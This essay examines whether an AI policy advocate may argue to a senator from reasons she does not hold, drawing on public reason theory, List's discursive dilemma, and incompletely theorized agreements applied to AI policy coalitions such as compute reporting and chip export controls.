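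The objection about authority applies to her more directly. If she took up counterintelligence last month because the senator's committee deals with it, she may be wrong about what it requires. She could explain her intentions, as Rawls requires, and still give him bad advice. Inviting the senator's staff to check her claims might prevent this.

Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) argues that judges meet the demands of legitimacy if they sincerely justify their decisions. Candor may be desirable, but a general duty of candor would require more than legitimacy does. Roughly, a sincere judge believes the justification she gives, and a candid judge also discloses other things that bear on the decision. If the same standards applied to the advocate, she could be sincere without being candid by giving the theft argument, which she believes, and not mentioning loss of control. But a judge's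 opinion is public and lawyers can criticize it, whereas people outside the room may never hear what the advocate told the senator.

### Agreement with no shared reason

In his reply to people who want everyone to state their deepest reasons, Rawls also rejects giving justifications "to particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered," because he thinks this fails to give citizens a shared basis for justification. Much multi-rationale advocacy fits this description fairly well.

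The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier disagree with him and defend the convergence view, which Schultz-Bergin (2021), in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, contrasts with the consensus view associated with Rawls. On the convergence view, a law can be justified to the public if every citizen has sufficient reason of her own to accept it, even if nobody else shares that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives the example of Albert and Betty, who accept the same rule because of their different religions. Convergence theorists would allow this kind of justification even if no reason for the rule appealed to both.

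Rawls does not require everyone to have the same reason either. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak consensus, Albert may support a rule because it promotes equality of opportunity and Betty because it protects religious freedom, as long as everyone accepts both as valid considerations. Weak consensus is usually enough for the advocate and the senator. The senator may think that loss of control is far-fetched, but he would presumably agree that it would be a good reason for the bill if it were likely. They both think public safety matters and disagree only about the facts. They would need the convergence view if the advocate supported the bill because she thought that only God should create minds.

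Kugelberg (2021), in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, proposes a standard between the two. A reason counts as public if each citizen can assess it by her own standards, whether or not others share them. Anna, a liberal egalitarian, and Beatrice, a Christian, can both assess the claim that society should care for the vulnerable, although Anna thinks it counts against legal assisted dying and Beatrice thinks it counts in favor. But Anna has no standards by which to assess the claim that life is a gift from the Christian God. By Kugelberg's standard, loss of control looks like a public reason, because the senator can ask engineers about the evidence. The advocate therefore can't justify keeping quiet about it, as a believer might about revelation, on the grounds that others have no means of evaluating it.

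The convergence view requires sufficient reasons for every citizen, so persuading 51 senators on different grounds would not be enough. Gaus also asks what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. If the theft argument depends on a mistake the senator would notice with a little thought, it does not give him a sufficient reason to support the bill, even if it impresses him.

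Gaus allows people to argue from premises they think false. In a passage that *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* quotes, he imagines discussing property rules with a colleague who bases morality on virtue. He thinks her theory is wrong but that she has good grounds for believing it, and he points out that it favors one rule over another. He sees no insincerity, manipulation or deception in this. That seems right, because he tells her that the conclusion follows from her theory, and colleagues in philosophy usually know which theories the other rejects. The senator doesn't know which views the advocate rejects. If she tells him only that reporting will prevent theft, he can't tell from her words that she is arguing from his premises.

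Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view, objects that people who offer arguments they think invalid fail to respect their listeners as citizens who can respond to moral reasons. Vallier agrees that dishonesty is disrespectful, but says we can forbid it without forbidding unshared reasons. Brian Carey proposes a rule that would do this. Under it, anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal should publicly declare whether she believes it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. The advocate would then have to say whether she thought the theft argument was enough, even if the senator never asked.

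*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* argues that honesty is not enough for public officials, because they hold power in trust. In its example, Ada and Ben own a grocery store together, and Ada spends the store's money on ice cream because she loves it. She treats Ben with disrespect even though she freely admits her reason. The comparison is not quite fair to religious officials, who usually think their reasons concern everyone's good, while Ada's taste has nothing to do with the good of the store. This further duty would also fall on the senator rather than the advocate. He could meet it by defending his vote with the theft argument, whatever she thought of it.

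### Whether such arguments reassure anyone

People in Rawls's ideal society want to act justly, but only if they can be confident that others will too. On Paul Weithman's interpretation, they gain this confidence by hearing one another argue from public reasons. In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, Kogelmann and Stich (2016) object that such talk can't give them this confidence, because an official who planned to impose his own religion could talk about equality as easily as anyone else. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* adds that public reason leaves many questions open, which lets people argue for whatever suits their private interests.

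Kogelmann and Stich think that convergence discourse, in which people offer reasons that others do not share, works better because it is a costly signal, meaning one that people without the commitment would not find worth sending. For example, an official might study another faith closely enough to argue from its premises. An official who meant to suppress that faith would have little reason to spend time on this. They conclude that a more diverse society can better solve the problem of assurance.

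*Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018) replies that constituents influence their representatives, so observers cannot tell how much an official gives up by making these arguments. An official with many Catholic voters may gain politically by arguing from Catholic premises. *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* formally compares public reason with convergence discourse in a society where enough people have stopped complying to threaten its stability. It finds that public reason fails completely to restore order, while convergence discourse does better but has serious limits.

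Kogelmann and Stich discuss officials' commitment to a just constitution, which is not in doubt when an advocate visits a senator. But their reasoning also applies to what the senator can learn about the advocate. She risks little by talking about national security in his office, and it may win his vote, so he learns almost nothing about her aims from it. If he belongs to the party of a president who has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", she would risk more by saying that she fears losing control of AI. By the logic of costly signals, he would learn more from that admission than from the security argument.

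### Constitutional rules and chip exports

Rawls limited his rules to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. The essentials include who may vote, how the government is structured and what basic rights citizens have, while basic justice includes matters like the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought citizens and legislators could vote according to their comprehensive views without giving a public justification. A license requirement for chip exports and a reporting threshold for training runs look like ordinary legislation.

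The rules also apply mainly to judges, government officials, candidates for office and the people who run their campaigns. They do not apply in what Rawls calls the background culture, which includes churches, universities and other associations. The advocate's policy group would belong there too. Rawls does ask ordinary citizens to think as if they were legislators and to hold officials to public reason, but this is a moral duty, not a legal one.

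Some philosophers doubt that Rawls could draw this line clearly. Kent Greenawalt points out that almost everything a government does affects basic rights or the distribution of resources, at least indirectly. A law that required permission to publish an AI model might well raise questions about free speech, though a duty to report a training run is much further from the line. Charles Larmore and Thomas Nagel would apply public reason wherever the state uses coercion, so it would cover all three AI policies whenever companies face penalties for disobeying.

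Even then, the rules might not exclude an argument about loss of control. Rawls mainly wanted to keep fundamental political decisions from resting on comprehensive doctrines, and a forecast about AI is not one. But he also asked citizens to rely on widely accepted facts and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. Experts dispute how likely people are to lose control of AI, so a strict follower of Rawls might instead defend a law by citing the risk that someone steals a model. She would need equal care with disputed claims about what a thief could do with it. The proviso would still allow her to mention loss of control, as long as she gave sufficient public reasons in due course.

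Rawls's rules do not cover the advocate's meeting with the senator, so she cannot say they required her to keep her fear to herself, and her critics cannot accuse her of breaking them by arguing about theft. His conditions for conjecture are harder to set aside. He wrote them for conversations about the basis of a constitution, but the ordinary reasons not to deceive listeners apply just as much when the subject is chips.

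## What a group has decided when its members' reasons differ

Suppose the senator votes for the compute reporting bill because he worries about theft, and the bill passes because enough colleagues vote for it for other reasons. The legislature has decided that companies must report, but whether it has also decided why is harder to say. List (2006) showed in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that the answer depends on what the members vote on.

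In a conclusion-based procedure, a group's members vote only on the policy, without giving their reasons. In a premise-based procedure, they vote on each possible reason but not on the policy itself, and whether it passes follows logically from the results. List connects the conclusion-based procedure with incompletely theorized agreements, a term he takes from Sunstein and extends from courts to groups of any kind.

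His main example is a legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. Three factions of equal size all want to protect it, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons, and each rejects the reasons of the other two. If they vote on the policy, it passes unanimously, but if they vote on the reasons, two-thirds of the members reject each one, so the legislature finds no reason to protect the habitat and leaves it unprotected. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the reasons imply one decision and a majority vote on the conclusion gives another.

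### Three reasons for compute reporting

A compute reporting bill could divide its supporters in the same way. In the table below, accepting a reason means believing that the bill would serve that purpose well enough to justify passing it.

| Faction (one-third each) | Warning of loss of control | Information for security agencies | Accountability for present harms | Pass the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
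| Worried about catastrophe | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Worried about foreign adversaries | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worried about present harms | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" here means more than a lack of interest. The members worried about catastrophe think that what the security agencies would learn is not worth a law. If they thought it was worth one, the security reason would have a two-thirds majority, and both procedures would pass the bill.

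The difference between a member's own reason and the one she offers therefore affects what the group has decided. An advocate who fears loss of control but also finds the security argument sufficient helps give the coalition a reason that most members accept. If she only pretends to find it sufficient, the coalition appears to have such a reason, but only a third of its members believe it.

### How often the two procedures disagree

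Suppose there are k possible reasons for a bill and any one of them would be enough. Each member accepts each reason with probability p, independently of her other judgments and of everyone else's. She rejects all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so she supports the bill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If that figure is above one-half, a large group will almost surely pass the bill. If p is below one-half, the group will almost surely reject every reason. Both things happen when

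1 − 0.5^(1/k) < p < 0.5.

The lower limit on each reason's popularity falls as a coalition can offer more reasons. It is about 0.29 with two reasons, 0.21 with three and 0.16 with four.

Suppose there are three reasons for a bill, and each member accepts each reason independently with probability p = 0.3. A member rejects all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so she accepts at least one with probability 0.657. If members vote for the bill whenever they accept at least one reason, it wins a majority in a legislature of 101 with probability 0.9994. Any given reason has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being accepted by a majority.

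List also estimated, without assuming a value for p, how often the procedures disagree. For a large group considering two reasons, they disagree in about a quarter of cases if every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, and in about an eighth if every probability distribution over those judgments is equally likely. List takes these figures to show that the dilemma deserves as much attention as better-known voting paradoxes, but not that real groups often face it.

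Many legislators defer to experts in their own party instead of judging independently, as Tan (2024) notes in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, and a few such experts may in effect decide for everyone. A legislature of 101 members then behaves more like a group of three or four, and probabilities that depend on large numbers no longer apply. Tan also cites Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who argued that roll-call votes in the United States fit a single scale from conservative to liberal. If members' judgments on the reasons lined up in this way, with the supporters of each reason all on one side of its opponents, the majority's judgments would match the middle member's and so be consistent. The three factions in the table cannot line up like this, because whichever faction is in the middle accepts a reason that both of its neighbors reject.

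A member's judgments about the three reasons may also depend on each other. If the same 30 percent of members accepted all three reasons and the rest accepted none, the bill would fail under both procedures. But if each member accepted at most one reason, 90 percent would support the bill, and the gap between support for the bill and support for each reason would be wider than if the judgments were independent.

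### When a policy needs several premises at once

The dilemma can also occur in reverse. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) discuss judges deciding whether someone has broken a contract. The claim succeeds only if there was a valid contract and a serious breach of it. A majority may accept each point even though most of the judges would dismiss the claim, because the two majorities are not made up of the same judges. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

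A reporting bill might likewise depend on the claims that the amount of computation identifies the models worth watching and that the government could act on what it learned. Anna accepts both claims, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Each claim gets two votes out of three, so the premise-based procedure passes the bill, although only Anna wants it. With two premises and independent judgments, a large group will almost surely accept each premise by majority while most members reject the bill, if each member accepts each premise with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71.

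The defense of multi-rationale advocacy starts from the fact that people can support the same policy for different reasons. In this case, a majority accepts each premise, but most members oppose the policy.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would give the group both its policy and consistent reasons. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do everything one would want. Suppose a group of three or more has to vote on several reasons, a conclusion and the logical connection between them. We might want the rule to

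- work for any combination of judgments, as long as each member is consistent;
- count all members equally;
- decide every question in the same way, looking only at members' judgments on that question;
- always give an answer; and
- never contradict itself.

No rule meets all five conditions.

A group therefore has to give up either voting on reasons, as in the conclusion-based procedure, or treating every question alike, as in the premise-based procedure, where the votes on the reasons decide the conclusion. Discussion may bring members' views close enough to remove the conflict, but List notes that this will not always work.

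A group could also require a larger majority. As Moen (2024) explains in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, if a group votes on k propositions and accepts or rejects each one only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members agree, the results are guaranteed to be consistent. The reporting table has five propositions: the three reasons, the bill, and the claim that any one of the reasons would justify it. Each decision would therefore need more than four-fifths of the members. The group would pass the bill unanimously but leave all three reasons undecided, since only two-thirds reject each one. This is again an incompletely theorized agreement, but the group reaches it after voting on the reasons.

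### Whether broad support shows that a policy is good

List's work on how well groups judge facts gives a reason for caution when supporters of a bill cite the breadth of their coalition as evidence in its favor. He starts from the Condorcet jury theorem: if each member of a group is more likely than not to judge a factual question correctly, and members judge independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows. But members who are reliable about each reason may be unreliable about the conclusion.

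Suppose all three reasons for the reporting bill are false, and each member has a 70 percent chance of judging any one of them correctly. Each member then has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly accepting any one reason and, by the earlier arithmetic, a 65.7 percent chance of accepting at least one. The legislature of 101 will therefore almost surely pass a bill for which there is no good reason. If the members voted on each reason separately, they would almost surely reject all three and get the right answer.

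In other cases a vote on the conclusion does better. List imagines a committee of scientists who must say whether significant global warming is under way when it could have any of several causes. If it is, each scientist will probably notice, but none is likely to identify the right cause. If the committee voted on each cause separately, it would reject them all and wrongly report that there was no warming. Supporters of compute reporting might say they are in the same position, because they all see that something is going wrong with the largest models and disagree only about what. But the reasons in the table look more like separate claims, since a member can be right about theft and know nothing about loss of control. Unless the factions are detecting the same trouble, the number of people who back the bill is little evidence of whether it is good.

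The harm a mistake would do matters too. List describes three judges who each think a defendant committed a different crime. All of them think he should go to prison, but a majority acquits him of every charge. In another case, three judges agree that a trial was unfair, but each for a different reason. The judgments follow the same pattern as in the habitat example. List would have the court decide the prison case by its votes on the reasons, since it must justify the sentence legally and avoid punishing an innocent person. He leans toward letting the judges order the retrial, because wrongly refusing one could also harm the defendant. A needless duty to report gives a company some extra paperwork, so the reporting bill seems closer to the retrial than to the prison sentence, although heavy penalties for companies that failed to report would weaken the comparison.

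### Incentives to misstate one's reasons

Asking a group to vote on its reasons gives members a motive to lie, even though it may seem a good way to promote honesty. List's example is a university committee that will grant tenure only to a candidate who excels at both teaching and research. One member opposes tenure because she thinks the candidate teaches superbly but does weak research. If the committee votes on the two requirements separately, she may do best to deny that the teaching is excellent. A single vote on tenure lets her vote no without misstating her view of the teaching.

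If the factions in the reporting table care mainly about passing the bill, each has an incentive to vote for all three reasons. The official record would then show unanimous support for three claims, each of which two-thirds of the members reject. List reports a general result, proved with Franz Dietrich, that when members care most about the outcome and vote accordingly, the premise-based procedure gives the same decision as an honest vote on the conclusion. However, the members may not believe the reasons the group adopts.

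Members who care most about the reasons would have no such motive. List suggests that public discussion might encourage this attitude and might also reduce lying, because others could expose it, but he treats both as open questions.

The conclusion-based procedure removes the incentive to lie when voting, but members and lobbyists can still have an incentive to lie while persuading one another beforehand. The advocate can tell the senator that she finds the security argument convincing when she does not, even if he then votes honestly.

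### Kugelberg's objection

Kugelberg (2024), in *Strong Political Liberalism*, argues that when legislators pass a law through an incompletely theorized agreement, the state cannot explain the law, even though each legislator can explain her vote. This problem remains even when every legislator is sincere and has a reason that all reasonable citizens could accept.

In one of Kugelberg's examples, three party leaders govern together and vote on a tax. Anna thinks they should adopt it only if it helps the worst off, and believes it will. Beatrice agrees with that test but thinks the tax will fail it. Charlotte also expects it to fail, but she would adopt it anyway to reduce inequality. The tax passes by two votes to one. A journalist asks whether the government believes such a tax is right only if it helps the worst off, and a majority of the leaders believe this. She asks whether the tax will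 help them, and a majority believe it won't. When she asks why the government adopted it, the leaders can only reply that they took a vote.

The government would do no better with the reporting bill. A majority would reject each reason for the law: that it gives useful warning of loss of control, that it helps security agencies enough to be worth having, and that it holds companies accountable for present harms. Kugelberg thinks citizens of such a state lose a form of political autonomy, because they cannot act together through their representatives as a body with its own reasons. The law also communicates less, since people learn what they must do but not why. And citizens who object to it have no official reasoning to challenge.

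Kugelberg doesn't object to a law that has several compatible reasons behind it. A register of training runs could serve all three purposes at once, and a legislature that believed it would serve them all could say so. The problem in the table is that a majority is against each purpose. Kugelberg expects agreement on reasons from legislatures and other official bodies, not from private citizens. A majority in these bodies should agree on the public reasons for a decision and on the other premises it needs. Legislators would vote on the premises, perhaps in committees, and the decision would follow from them.

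Kugelberg accepts that this could produce laws that most legislators oppose, as with Anna, Ben and Carla. The justification is that political power is a public power, so a law should make sense as an act of government and need not match what each legislator privately prefers. The procedure is harder to accept when the premises are alternative reasons for the same policy. Moen imagines three Belgian regions that all favor a common currency, one because it would lower transaction costs, another because it would improve inflation, and the third because it would reduce interest rates. A vote on the premises would reject the currency even though all three regions want it. The reporting bill, which everyone also wanted, would fail in the same way.

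Defenders of the convergence view can also question whether the state needs a reason of its own. The principle of public justification in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* (Billingham 2016) concerns the reasons of each reasonable citizen, so a law could satisfy it even if the legislature had no collective reason. Citizens could still challenge the law by disputing each faction's reason separately, though this is slower than refuting a single official argument. If someone shows that a register would be useless to security agencies, the bill loses a third of its support. If she also shows that it would do nothing about present harms, it loses its majority.

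Moen's proposal seems the best reply, because it addresses most of Kugelberg's concern without giving up a bill that everyone wants. He agrees that groups should give collective reasons, and thinks members should look for them by discussing the matter and learning each other's views. They may rewrite a proposed reason until more of them can support it, and they may accept it as the group's reason without claiming to hold it personally. The three factions might agree, for instance, that the government knows too little about the largest training runs to protect the public. Each would have its own idea of the danger, but all could defend that statement to a journalist.

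Accepting a reason in this sense need not be dishonest if everyone understands what the members are doing, as readers of a joint judicial opinion usually do. Moen's reply therefore helps a legislature explain its law, but it doesn't excuse an advocate who privately presents a negotiated reason as her own conviction.

### Interpreting a law without an agreed purpose

The lack of a shared reason causes more practical trouble after the bill becomes law. Suppose the law requires a company to file a report whenever it uses more than a set amount of computation to train "a new model." If a company uses that much to further train a model it has already reported, it is unclear whether it must report again.

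Legislators who fear loss of control would say yes, because more training may give the model abilities that nobody has checked. Those who worry about foreign adversaries may say no, because the agencies already know who has the model. Those who care about present harms would want to know whether the public will use the new version. A judge who asks which of these purposes the majority had will find that it rejected all of them. Kugelberg points out that judges in many legal systems need to know a law's purpose to apply it to situations nobody foresaw, and that people can comply more easily with a complicated law when they have at least a general sense of what it is for.

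Some legal theorists doubt that a legislature ever has a purpose beyond the words it enacts. Tan quotes a majority of the High Court of Australia, which said that legislative intention is not a collective mental state, and that such a state is "a fiction which serves no useful purpose." Tan thinks judges can sometimes find an intention by checking whether enough legislators shared it. He cites a proposal by Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast that, when factions had different motives, judges look to the pivotal legislators, who wanted a moderate version of the bill and so had to explain it carefully. That could help if the factions disagreed about how strict the reporting law should be. It is less useful if they wanted the same text for unrelated reasons, because then no faction holds a middle position.

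In *Legislative Intent and Agency*, Collins and Tan (2024) argue instead that a legislature can have intentions of its own, which depend on its procedures and not on what its members privately think. Using Australia as their example, they would look for a law's purpose in its text, its explanatory memorandum, the minister's speech introducing it, committee reports, other statutes and generally known facts. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025) replies that legislatures are not complex enough to have intentions in this sense. A judge could set that dispute aside and treat the documents as the best available guide to the law's purpose.

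Official documents can give a judge a purpose even when the legislators shared none, but that purpose depends on what the drafters write. If the factions list all three purposes without ranking them, the judge still has to choose. If they say only that the government knows too little about the largest training runs, she can't tell from that whether the government needs to hear about the same model twice. If the minister's speech and the memorandum mention only theft, because that argument won votes, she has good grounds to read the law as a security measure and excuse the company from a second report. The advocate who supplied the theft argument would then lose the report she most wanted.

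## Applying the idea to AI policy, where advocates are not judges

Sunstein wrote about courts, and List wrote about groups that vote. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, made the first detailed case for applying incompletely theorized agreements to AI. They wanted researchers who often disagreed in public to support the same policies, and did not have in mind an advocate visiting a senator.

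Some of those researchers studied problems that were already visible, such as biased algorithms. Others worried about less certain, more distant problems, including those that might come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything people can. Stix and Maas thought people exaggerated this split, but feared that believing in it could make it real. The researchers disagreed partly about evidence. If a current system fails strangely, one researcher may see a small-scale version of the trouble that more capable systems will cause, while another thinks nobody can extrapolate that far. They also disagreed about which work was worth doing. Someone who expects future AI to work quite differently may doubt that today's rules will fit it.

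The split is also political. According to Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, AI ethicists emphasize labor, racial and environmental harms, which echo the concerns of the left, while many people who fear catastrophe are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. Opponents of regulation often ignore this difference. For example, one venture capitalist lumps "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together in a manifesto.

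### The Stix and Maas proposal

Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the parties share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. A dispute counts as intractable if nobody is likely to settle it soon, or if people lack the time and capacity to work through it. They apply this to scientific uncertainty as well as to ethics, which matters for AI because much of the argument is about what future systems will do.

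They thought the need was urgent because AI policy was a young field whose assumptions would soon become hard to change. If researchers argued in public, policymakers might begin to treat them as competing interest groups, and other coalitions might organize faster.

Stix and Maas support their call for cooperation with three episodes from other technologies. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers culminated in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The quarrel left the public with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met with lawyers at Asilomar, in California, to set standards for recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. Their open discussion interested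 the public and gave policymakers a starting point. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists joined to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped lead to the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

Three selected cases can't show that united experts usually get the policies they want. They also provide little evidence about agreement without shared reasons. The missile scientists persuaded officials with a common account of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they agreed on the theory as well as the policy. The cases support cooperation in general better than they support the particular kind that Stix and Maas recommend.

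Stix and Maas name four areas where researchers with different concerns might agree.

- **Publishing research that others could misuse.** Some researchers worry about criminals and disinformation, and others about the eventual open release of far more advanced systems. Both might want authors to think about misuse before they publish.
- **Military AI.** Activists, lawyers and organizations with longer-term concerns had already campaigned together for years.
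- **Public debate.** AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for a society to make informed decisions about anything, including AI.
- **Surveillance and hidden influence.** Some people object to what companies and governments already do with these tools. Others fear that one generation or party could someday use them to fix its values in place indefinitely.

Export controls and compute reporting are not on the list. Evaluations come closer to being on it, since Stix and Maas give a certification scheme with specified safety tests as an example of a suitably concrete policy.

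They expect several benefits from such agreements. The public would be less confused, and policymakers would receive integrated proposals from one community of experts. Researchers could write rules for specific problems that did not assume AI would advance but would still be useful if it did, and could connect work in areas like health care and the military, which often face versions of the same problem.

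Stix and Maas acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. People who skip the underlying argument may not know where their agreement stops, so it can break down suddenly when a new question arises. They may also settle on one policy when further discussion might have led them all to prefer another. For these reasons Stix and Maas regard the agreement as a stopgap, and they acknowledge that others may deny that AI issues are urgent or that the disputes are intractable. Stix and Maas worry most about agreements on vague principles, such as that developers should act responsibly, because these produce no policy and still make it harder for people to discuss their differences.

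The researchers know that they disagree, because they have said so in print, and nothing in the proposal concerns hidden motives. But Stix and Maas do not settle what the researchers should tell policymakers. They assume that experts have more influence as a united front. Researchers who agree on a policy can either disclose or conceal the differences behind their agreement. If they conceal them, they still have an incompletely theorized agreement with one another, but the official they are advising is in the same position as the senator.

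### Four open agreements

Since then, people with very different views of AI have tried several times to find common ground in public. Four attempts from November 2025 to November 2026 show how much they can agree on while admitting they disagree, and how much their readers learn about the disagreement.

The most candid of the four came from two groups of forecasters. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world radically within about a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups list eleven points of agreement. Some are forecasts, but others are close to policy. Both groups think that developers should have to disclose their safety measures,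 that independent auditors should evaluate models during and at the end of training, and that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry.

They also say where they disagree. Both sides think nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both sides also want governments to watch for a company that uses AI to improve its own AI rapidly and in secret. *AI 2027* holds that this could make AI's abilities grow extremely fast, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow it down. But they agree that secrecy would hinder oversight.

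The co-authors all oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, but a footnote describes when this agreement might end. The *AI 2027* authors think it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Disclosing this is a good answer to Stix and Maas's worry about sudden breakdowns, because readers and co-authors can see in advance where the parties may disagree.

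The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote a draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result was something like a joint judicial opinion, but it is not detailed enough to write a law from. It does not specify which training runs developers must report, what auditors should test for, or what happens if a model fails.

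Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden's, gave a common reason more prominence than their differences. They began their *New York Times* op-ed, which also appears as the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), by saying that they came from different parties but agreed that AI posed immediate risks to national security. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, and told readers that they "disagree on plenty." This fits Sunstein's definition well, because they agreed on a result and on a fairly modest reason for it without trying to settle their wider political disagreements.

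In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest terms that other people might accept. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it and competing powers remain stable enough for anyone to bring that about. In an introduction for Chinese readers with the same title, Yuan (2026) describes the debate as one between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan also notes the paper's claim that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

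Readers of the RAND paper know about the dispute, because the paper's stated purpose is to make a polarized debate more productive. But a proposal by five researchers is not yet an agreement between the camps, and its terms are very general. Someone could appeal to global stability to support chip export controls, because they keep a dangerous technology from spreading among rivals, or to oppose them, because they make the rivals more hostile. Such general terms might still help people begin a discussion, but in a basis for legislation, their generality is the weakness that Stix and Maas feared most.

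The widest coalition of the four criticized a company, the AI developer Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first." They also accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company." The statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

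The signers include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Soares and Connor Leahy, who have both urged people to say openly what they fear from AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks: "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

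So the public knew that the signers disagreed, but not why each of them had signed. One charge, that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", could cover quite different complaints. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Someone who thinks AI is already overregulated could sign the same sentence because they believe Anthropic wants rules that would burden its smaller competitors. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary on Ball and Buchanan's op-ed, makes that complaint about mandatory audits.

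These signers would probably disagree if someone turned the statement into a bill. The statement criticizes a company without proposing a law, and people who want AI development to stop would want a different law from people who want it to go faster. The number of signers also does not show that the charges are fair, since List's arithmetic gives little reason to trust a conclusion merely because many people reach it for different reasons.

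### From the courtroom to the senator's office

In all four cases, readers could learn that the people involved disagreed about something important. The advocate who talks to the senator only about theft has not told him that any such disagreement exists. Before she can defend herself with Sunstein's idea, she has to show that it applies to someone in her position.

List notes that Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements refers only to judicial decisions, and that Sunstein elsewhere defends deliberative democracy, in which people exchange reasons before making political decisions. The first point is a little too strict, since Sunstein briefly extends the idea to ordinary democratic discussion. An advocate who is not a judge can therefore appeal to his account, but not to his arguments about precedent and unelected power.

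The harder problem is that judges work under conditions the advocate does not share. They hear the same case and discuss it with colleagues whose views they have often known for years. They publish a reason that those who sign are prepared to defend, and a judge who cannot accept it can write a separate opinion. No judge controls what the others know about the disagreement, but in the senator's office the advocate controls nearly all of what he hears about it. She chooses the subject, and he may never hear the arguments she would have made to someone else.

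She can also choose a different reason for each listener. Suppose she tells the senator about theft, tells a second senator that reports would help hold companies accountable for present harms, and tells a third about loss of control. All three back the bill, and each may assume that the others share his reason. Only she knows that their reasons differ. Stix and Maas worried that nobody in an agreement would know where it might break down, but here she does. When the three offices begin to negotiate over which companies must report, she can steer them around their disagreement or take advantage of it.

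The meeting also doesn't clearly satisfy Stix and Maas's two conditions. The advocate may have good reason to think the bill is urgent, but she can't say that her disagreement with the senator is intractable, because they have never discussed it. He has hardly thought about her fears about loss of control, rather than rejected them. A short conversation might persuade him, or persuade her that she had overlooked something.

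She might reply that she has only twenty minutes, and that Stix and Maas also count disputes people lack the time to work through. That would excuse her from arguing about loss of control, but she could mention it in one sentence. Leaving it out also risks the premature agreement that Stix and Maas describe. If the senator knew what worried her most, he might find a reporting requirement too weak and support mandatory evaluations instead.

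### What the parties have to know

People who make an incompletely theorized agreement agree to leave a question open. The commissioners who wrote the federal sentencing guidelines knew they disagreed about the purpose of punishment, and chose a method that did not require an answer. If one commissioner had secretly held a theory of punishment and steered the others toward guidelines that carried it out, the others would still have agreed on the guidelines, but they would not have agreed to leave her theory out, because they would not have known about it.

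For the defense to hold, the parties must know that they support the policy for different reasons, at least where the difference could affect what they do next. Two senators who both worry about theft, one because of cyberattacks and the other because of lost trade secrets, may never need to discuss that difference. The advocate and the senator differ more, because the senator might want to repeal the reporting requirement once theft was no longer a danger, while the advocate would want to keep it.

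The condition does not require anyone to know everyone else's exact reasons. A judge can sign a joint opinion without knowing her colleague's theory of equality, as long as she knows he may not share hers. The people who signed the statement about Anthropic could hardly have learned the motives of a thousand others, but they could see from the list of signers that they were part of a varied group.

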